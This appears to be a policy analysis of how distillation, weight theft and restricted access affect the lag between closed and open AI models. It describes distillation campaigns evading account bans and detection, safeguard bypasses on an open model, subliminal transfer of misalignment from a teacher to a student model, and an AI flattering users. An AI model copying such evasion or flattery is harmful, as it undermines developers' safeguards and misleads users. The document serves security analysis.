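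A company that distills its own model can use more than the text. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on a teacher's full set of probabilities. For a language model, this means minimizing

$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

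Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position *t*, and *v* runs over every possible next token. The teacher's probabilities are *p* and the student's are *q*. The sum is smallest when *q* matches *p*.

Outsiders usually get only the text, which means the one token the teacher chose at each position. They can minimize

$$-\sum_{t}\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

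Suppose the teacher gives one token a 70% chance of coming next, another 25% and a third 5%. A student trained on the full probabilities gets all three numbers from a single example, while one trained only on text gets one token and needs many similar examples to learn the proportions. If the collector keeps a fair sample of what the teacher writes, both kinds of training push the student in the same direction when averaged over enough answers. More text can therefore make up for some of the missing detail.

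Training on a closed model's written reasoning can improve another model a lot. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 0.76% before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. When the training text included reasoning from small commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models, it scored between 52% and 55%. Part of that gain probably came from simply learning to lay out an answer. On a harder set of problems, the reasoning helped much less. The model scored 11% with answers alone and 12% to 16% with reasoning.

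The student's base model also matters. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of several sizes, the largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%.

Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which the student improves through its own trial and error. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on the same mathematics questions in different ways. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. A developer still needs its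 own computing power and a large supply of tasks with checkable answers for that second stage. (It can use the closed model there too, by having it grade the student's attempts.)

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic had measured.

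| Developer | Reported | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of other answers |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

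According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Uren thought the hacker who broke into 14 companies could have used Qwen 3.6 instead of Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

Shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of developing the model by distilling Claude Fable 5. He said Moonshot used an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, but CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he didn't explain how the government knew. The security company Graphistry had already suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal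 distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named six companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai. The advisory says Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies call distillation "the core" of how these companies build models.

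None of the six firms commented on the advisory, and Moonshot and Z.ai did not respond to reporters' questions. Alibaba gave no immediate response to an earlier accusation from Anthropic, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on the companies' behalf in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence behind them and were a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between US and Chinese releases.

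The timing argument partly holds for Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Because Fable 5 was suspended in June, the public had been able to use it for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot can't have built most of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Fable 5's answers in that time. But it could have used them late in training, and it could have been collecting answers from older Claude models for much longer. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

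The evidence that somebody collected Claude's outputs on a huge scale is fairly strong. Anthropic could see the traffic, traced some of it to particular researchers, and says other companies noticed the same actors on their services. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports. The evidence that any particular model owes its abilities to Claude is weaker. Establishing that would require comparing the model with a version trained without Claude's outputs, which only the accused developer could do.

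### How much distillation shortens the lag

Nobody has a good estimate of this effect in months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) instead estimates the saving in computing power. It tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer get close to the best models' broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

That conclusion rests on scattered evidence. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen models reduced the computing power needed several-fold on one science test but by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test, so the saving depends heavily on the task. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of how it was trained, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

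Even a several-fold saving in computing power could matter. If a developer's effective computing power (its chips combined with the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor of *g* each year, a *k*-fold saving is roughly equivalent to $12 \log k / \log g$ months of growth. With a threefold saving, this comes to 5.7 months if effective computing power grows tenfold a year and 9.5 months if it grows fourfold. Both figures are large next to a lag of four to seven months, but they are probably too high because they assume that ability depends only on computing power and that the saving applies to all of the training. A distiller also has to wait for the teacher's release, then collect answers and train and test the student. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes three months, although a developer that already has a strong base model could add a final stage faster.

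The measured lags don't show how much distillation helps open models catch up. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while several of the alleged campaigns were running. Distillation may have done little, or the lag might have grown more without it.

Some models suspected of being distilled also perform better than a pure copy should. Kimi K3 ranked ahead of Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, and Arena's chief executive told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security practitioner's blog post, reports that GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, on a private hacking test. These results don't refute the accusations, because a partly distilled model can still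 surpass its teacher through reinforcement learning, but they suggest that distillation isn't the whole explanation for a short lag.

### Did Claude's safeguards weaken Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits than its general scores suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. Moonshot could have copied Claude's programming and general knowledge while missing most of its skill at building exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with such safeguards off, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have seen through the public service.

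If this is right, a safeguard against misuse also limits copying, which would make it considerably more valuable. One reported case supports this. According to an Anthropic report that Javaheri and colleagues cite, Fable 5's safeguards stopped another developer's attempt to use it to improve the hacking skills of the developer's own model.

GLM-5.2 is evidence against the hypothesis. The US government says Z.ai also distilled Claude, yet CAISI (2026) found the model closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Z.ai may have found hacking examples elsewhere or trained for the skill directly. Moonshot could presumably have done the same.

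Older Claude models also had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Criminals and spies got Opus models to do a lot of hacking in 2026, so a determined collector could probably have gotten some hacking examples from those models too. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This suggests that gaps in the copied data are only a partial barrier. It doesn't contradict The Decoder's explanation outright, since Kimi K3 did have considerable hacking ability.

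A simpler explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into hacking. Developers can improve this skill quickly when they work on it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 improved most in agentic coding and cybersecurity, according to Z.ai's own tests. Kimi K3's general scores may also overstate its abilities. A US State Department cable from April, quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, said that secretly distilled models appear comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't reproduce its full performance. If that is true of Kimi K3, it should also have fallen short on difficult tasks that Claude's classifiers allow.

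The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Anthropic could test it by distilling the same student twice, once with the classifiers on and once with them off, and then giving both students the same reinforcement learning. Whatever caused the weakness, Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking three months later.

### What a later fix cannot reach

Patching a closed model changes its future answers, but neither patching nor withdrawing it affects the transcripts a collector has already saved or the student models trained on them. Some collectors also buy transcripts from services that resell access to Claude and keep their users' exchanges, so more than one company may hold copies.

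A copier can finish collecting a closed model's outputs long before a fix is ready. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If its exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, its busiest day would have produced about 23 billion tokens, nearly six times the roughly 4 billion needed to distill DeepSeek-R1. If distillation cut the lag in the earlier example from six months to four, the fix would prevent 1.84 units of harm rather than 3.28.

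A safeguard does more against copying if it is on from the day of release. If the developer adds a filter two months later, anyone collecting the model's answers to train another model keeps the ones the filter would have blocked. The timing may matter more in biology than in hacking, because a model learning to hack can make up for missing examples through practice that a computer checks quickly.

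#### Inherited faults

Distillation can also pass one model's fault to another, at least when the fault shows in the text. Anyone who collected GPT-4o's answers during the five days in April 2025 when it was flattering users would have had flattering examples in their data. OpenAI's rollback couldn't remove those examples, so a model trained on them might have kept flattering people after GPT-4o stopped. Once the fault became public, though, a careful developer could have discarded the answers from those days.

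Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model without showing in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence and trained a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that training on insecure code had made broadly malicious, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none.

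But this hidden transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student had different base models. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. Moonshot and Z.ai train their own base models, so Kimi and GLM are unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden traits this way. The danger is greater when a company distills one version of its own model into another, or when people do the same with an open-weight model and its variants. In those cases, filtering the text may not keep a fault out of the student.

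Safeguards carry over less reliably than abilities do. A student model can learn to refuse requests if the transcripts include refusals, but whoever collects the transcripts has little reason to keep those. The student also doesn't acquire the teacher's safety classifiers, because they are separate systems.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Banning accounts slows collectors down, but they replace the accounts quickly. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second group. In another case, a single reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some collectors use access keys stolen from real customers, so cutting off a key can also disrupt the business that owns it. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups because collectors often pose as these, so honest applicants now have to prove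 more.

Rate limits have a similar weakness. In the campaign Anthropic reported in June, almost 25,000 accounts generated 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or about 26 per account per day if all of them were active. An honest programmer using a coding agent may make far more requests. A limit low enough to stop the collectors would make the service useless to many paying customers, and the collectors could respond by opening more accounts.

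Most closed services hide the model's full reasoning and show users a summary. This gives honest users less information for checking an answer, and it may do little to prevent copying. Javaheri and colleagues trained one group of student models on the full hidden reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and another on approximate reasoning rebuilt from the summaries and answers. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed similarly. The students were small and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large coding model. But it suggests that a defense that seems to work right after distillation may fail once the copier trains the student further.

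The same thing happened in a test of a method that alters a teacher's outputs to make them worse training material. The alterations hurt the student at first, but after reinforcement learning, students trained on lightly or moderately altered text did almost as well as one trained on normal text. Even the lightest setting reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, which would probably drive customers away. Stronger alterations did lasting damage to the student, mainly because they made the teacher so bad.

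The US agencies recommend a more targeted version, in which a provider subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. In programming or medicine, those answers could cause harm.

Detection across many accounts looks more promising, because a prompt that seems innocent on its own looks suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of it arrive. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the public reports that such detection generally happens after the fact. Detection also requires providers to keep and search their customers' exchanges, and to share information about suspects with one another. Requests forwarded from another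 company's real customers, as in the Moonshot case, are especially hard to spot because they are genuine and come from many different people.

Blocking a narrow category of answers, as Fable 5 does with hacking, protects less but has little effect on most customers, though defenders who need those answers lose them. A developer can also keep its strongest model from the general public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. But it gives up the revenue from everyone else, and the selected customers could still leak or resell what the models write.

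## Theft of a closed model's weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the model itself and can use it as soon as they have machines to run it on. Training another model on its outputs takes months of work and produces an imitation.

When a closed model's weights are stolen, the developer immediately loses control of the stolen copy. As with downloaded open weights, nobody monitors the requests, fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, and later fixes don't reach the copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could also redistribute the model without its refusals at scale. A company has to consider its reputation, customers and lawyers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief has no such constraints.

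A thief can also distill the model better than an outsider can, because the weights give the full probabilities for every token and the developer has no account to ban. But the thief doesn't get the developer's later improvements, so once open-weight models catch up, the stolen copy offers little that people can't download anyway.

### Secret copies and public leaks

If an intelligence agency steals a model and keeps the copy to itself, the extra harm comes only from that agency. Everyone else still has to use the developer's service, so a patch still restricts them. But the agency could be more dangerous than all the other misusers together. It has good reason to hide the theft, because potential victims who knew about it could prepare. A criminal group might instead sell access to its copy, which would let its customers do harm too, even though the weights stay in one place.

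A public leak has the same effect as an open-weight release, so the catch-up lag ends the day of the leak. The developer at least finds out and can warn people.

Even if the thief keeps the stolen weights secret, someone else could steal and publish them. Someone stole hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, for example, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of them in 2017.

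The best-known leak of weights followed Meta's announcement of LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The leak didn't require a break-in, because Meta had already sent the weights to outsiders. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but many people already had them, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops.

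LLaMA was not the most capable model of its time, so its leak is better evidence of how fast leaked weights spread than of how much harm they do. In July 2023, Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. If Meta would have done this even without the leak, the leak brought public access to Llama weights forward by about four and a half months.

### Stolen access is not stolen weights

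Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in 2026. Several incidents that can sound like model theft were something else.

Someone who steals an access key can use a model but doesn't get its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key to several Claude models, including Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, says they had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, and that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody reached the weights. If the contractors had copied them, nothing Anthropic did in those 90 minutes would have stopped them from using the model. Stolen access can still do lasting damage. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk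 Report*, worried most that somebody might have used the key for distillation.

Developers also usually guard a model's weights more closely than the rest of their systems, so an attacker who breaks into a company may not reach them. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). This doesn't show that they could have taken a model, but a state agency could presumably get further than a small private firm.

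The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and a state that succeeded would have no reason to announce it.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the current practice for protecting weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report that Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute. They wanted to give developers and policymakers a shared language for describing threats and defenses. According to Irregular, which Lahav runs, the report identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each class.

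| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | State agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for national security because protection against states begins at SL4. SL5, the top level, is much harder to reach than SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from May 2026 to turn SL5 into concrete requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

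### What level developers have reached

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was well below what they would need against China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but outsiders can miss weaknesses as well as defenses.

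Anthropic agrees with the reviewers on the larger point. Its security standard for its most capable models covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-like resources, and sophisticated insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. In its August report, it still excluded states and sophisticated insiders, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

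Part of the dispute over SL3 may arise because RAND's third level covers insiders, while Anthropic's standard covers only unsophisticated ones. Anthropic narrowed that standard in May 2025. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's third version, from February 2026, recommends stronger security for the industry than Anthropic has achieved. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that version names SL4 and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

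Less is known about most other developers, and Bengio and colleagues note that some have made no public security commitments. Written commitments can also be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors" once its models show dangerous abilities. The reviewers scored the developer's framework at 0% for measurable security thresholds because it gave none.

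Developers' defenses mostly make theft slower and easier to notice. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which slows theft because a large model's weights take up terabytes. It also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Its August report listed ten such controls, but the caveats on six were blacked out, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

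Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder. Developers are running their models in more data centers, and some of their owners have better security than others. As developers block other ways of getting a model's abilities, such as fake accounts and distillation, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

### How much theft shortens the lag

Suppose that each month there is the same small chance, *λ*, that somebody steals a model and publishes its weights. If nobody does, the capability becomes open after the usual catch-up lag, *L*. The chance that no leak has happened by time *t* is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and adding this up over the lag gives the expected time before the capability is open:

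$$\int_0^L e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda L}}{\lambda}$$

Nobody knows the real value of *λ*. The table uses 1% a month as an illustration.

| Lag without theft | Expected time until open | Share of the lag lost | Chance of a leak during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.8 months | 3% | 6% |
| 12 months | 11.3 months | 6% | 11% |
| 36 months | 30.2 months | 16% | 30% |

Theft takes a larger share of a long lead because thieves have more months to succeed and a successful theft can wipe out more of the lead. When *λL* is small, the share lost is about *λL*/2, so doubling the lag roughly doubles that share.

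Hardly any developer would lose the average 3% of its lead. With a six-month lag, 94% of developers would keep the full six months, and the other 6% would suffer a leak, on average about three months after release. In the earlier example, where a fix was ready after two and a half months, a leak at three months would leave the fix only two weeks of full effect.

For a very dangerous model, the number of months lost may be the wrong measure. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a leak in its first month could do more harm than all the other leaks in the table, so even a 1% chance of such a leak is not a small risk.

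The formula also leaves out secret theft. If a state steals a model and never publishes it, the calculated lag doesn't change, but the developer can no longer stop that state from using the model. If nobody notices the theft, the developer will keep assuming that its fixes reach every copy.

Theft can also happen before release. If a developer holds a finished model for three months before releasing it, the same 1% monthly chance gives a 3% chance that the weights are public by release. In that case, even a fix made before release would also come too late.

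### Does a short lag make security less worthwhile?

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) says better protection could be very expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams at AI companies as trying not to slow development down. The expense can look hard to justify if open-weight models will have the same abilities in six months. In the calculation above, preventing every leak would lengthen a six-month lag by only about five days on average.

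A short lag also limits what a state can gain from theft. *AI Security Priorities* says that an adversary who stole weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for hacking ability, where open-weight models trail released closed ones by about four to seven months. A government whose own companies are that close behind would gain only months, unless the leading companies pull further ahead.

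But the calculation covers only one model, and developers keep making new ones. A developer that stays six months ahead of open-weight models always has at least one model without an open equivalent. A thief who could steal each new model would never have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

The most valuable models to steal may also be ones that no customer can use yet, and the published lags leave these models out. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, and Mowshowitz thought its theft would be extremely bad. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

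Releasing models in stages increases this risk, because a developer that holds back its strongest models until their safeguards are ready has dangerous models on its computers for longer. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was holding models back in this way. The delay protects the public only if nobody steals the models in the meantime.

Developers also can't wait until they have a long lead over open models to improve security. Bengio and colleagues write that some of the necessary measures, such as securing facilities and the supply of hardware, would probably take years. A company that wants to protect its models from theft by states in 2029 may have to start now, whatever the lag is this year.

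The short lag helps a developer decide which models to protect most. Once people can download an equally dangerous model, spending more to keep an old model's weights secret does little for public safety. The developer can concentrate on its newest and unreleased models, and on any older one that is still ahead of open models in a dangerous field. If open-weight models take longer to catch up in biology than in hacking, for example, an older model may still need strong protection because of the information it can give about viruses, even after open models match its hacking ability.

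## What restricted access to Claude Mythos achieved before open models caught up

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it thought the model was too good at hacking. It gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so that they could repair their systems before anyone else had a similar tool. By November, an open-weight model was available that did about as well as Mythos Preview's successor on some simulated attacks. The months in between are the best evidence so far of what defenders get done before open models catch up.

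### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the program on April 7 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

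By then Anthropic had spent a few weeks running the model on widely used software and had found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

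Anthropic wrote that models with similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that defending the world's computer systems might take years. The restricted-access program therefore had less time from the start than the work might need.

Later comparisons with open models use different versions of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Glasswing partners received in April. Mythos 5 followed on June 9 and was modestly better. It succeeded in 36.7% of runs on Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

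For about two months, only selected organizations had access to a model of this class, apart from the contractors who got hold of an access key that spring. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, to everyone. After that, Anthropic relied on its classifiers to keep the hacking ability from the public, and only the version with fewer safeguards stayed restricted.

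### Vulnerabilities found

Mozilla has published some of the clearest results. Earlier in the year it had scanned Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) adds that 180 of the 271 were high severity, meaning an attacker might exploit them just by getting someone to visit a malicious page. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities from all sources in April, about 20 times its 2025 monthly average of 21.5.

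If Mozilla used the early version that Epoch AI describes, it found those 271 flaws with a model about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released publicly in late April. Mozilla's head start over an attacker using GPT-5.5 may therefore have been only a few weeks, although the attacker would have had to get around OpenAI's safeguards.

Anthropic published its first overall results on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

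It is less clear that defenders needed Mythos Preview to find these flaws. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organizations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. According to the startup AISLE, small open models can also spot some of the flaws that Anthropic presented as examples. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in it. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details.

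The evidence is much stronger that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building exploits, or turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploits, and put the April version roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

So the restriction probably mattered most for exploits, which few people outside the program could have built as well. The defenders' gains came more from a well-funded search for flaws, part of which they could have done with models already on sale. But the skills of finding and exploiting flaws overlap. A model that can attack a suspected flaw can also confirm that it is real, and Cloudflare's team thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. This saves defenders a lot of time, because checking reports is slow.

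### Fixes written

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it. Besides the partners' own systems, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table shows Anthropic's progress on the high- and critical-severity flaws as of May 22.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
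| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking them, because the maintainers preferred to get them directly.)

If the unchecked flaws turn out to be real as often as the checked ones did, these projects contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, includes flaws of every severity and counts 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, or 6%.

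Schneier suspected something "fishy" in the data because so few flaws had patches, but Anthropic's explanation seems adequate. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and much of that time remained. Some had probably patched flaws without announcing it. Others were overwhelmed, and a few asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this figure presumably covers only flaws that already have patches, which leaves out those taking the longest.

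Checking and reporting were slow too. If Anthropic began reporting flaws on April 7, it reported 530 in 45 days. At that rate, reporting all 3,900 would take about eleven months. By late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic would have reported about 1,700, and maintainers would still have been working on many of those. This projection is rough because Anthropic had started scanning before April, so its real pace that spring was probably lower, and it could have hired more people to check flaws over the summer.

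Companies fixed their own code faster. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm and Glasswing partner, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anyone could buy Opus 4.7, so those patches didn't depend on access to Mythos, although publicity about Mythos may have encouraged companies to look for vulnerabilities.

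### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about ten weeks after the Glasswing announcement. It did well on bug-finding and other security tests by the companies Semgrep and Graphistry. Axios compared its general ability as an agent to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and said it cost roughly half as much to run. Neither of those is a Mythos model, so the release of GLM-5.2 didn't mean that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview.

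GLM-5.3 came much closer. When Z.ai announced it in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test involving known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine. ExploitBench is the better comparison here because Epoch AI had concluded in June that the best models were close to CyberGym's practical maximum.

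Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of this improvement to further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation. Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than it expected, but according to Axios, it had also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. A lag measured in June could therefore be out of date by August, even if no one trains a new base model.

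According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT license after the two-week hold. That license lets people use and change the model almost however they like, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could no longer control what they did with it. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

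A news story by Baptista and Chen describes the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few developers of closed models. The company claims that GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of them are of high or critical severity. If that is right, open-weight models were also contributing to the repairs, while adding to the maintainers' backlog.

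Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start that Glasswing gave defenders. By that measure, the head start lasted a little over four and a half months, from the Glasswing announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. Barry put it six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, although no open model had done better.

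### "Black October" and uninstalled fixes

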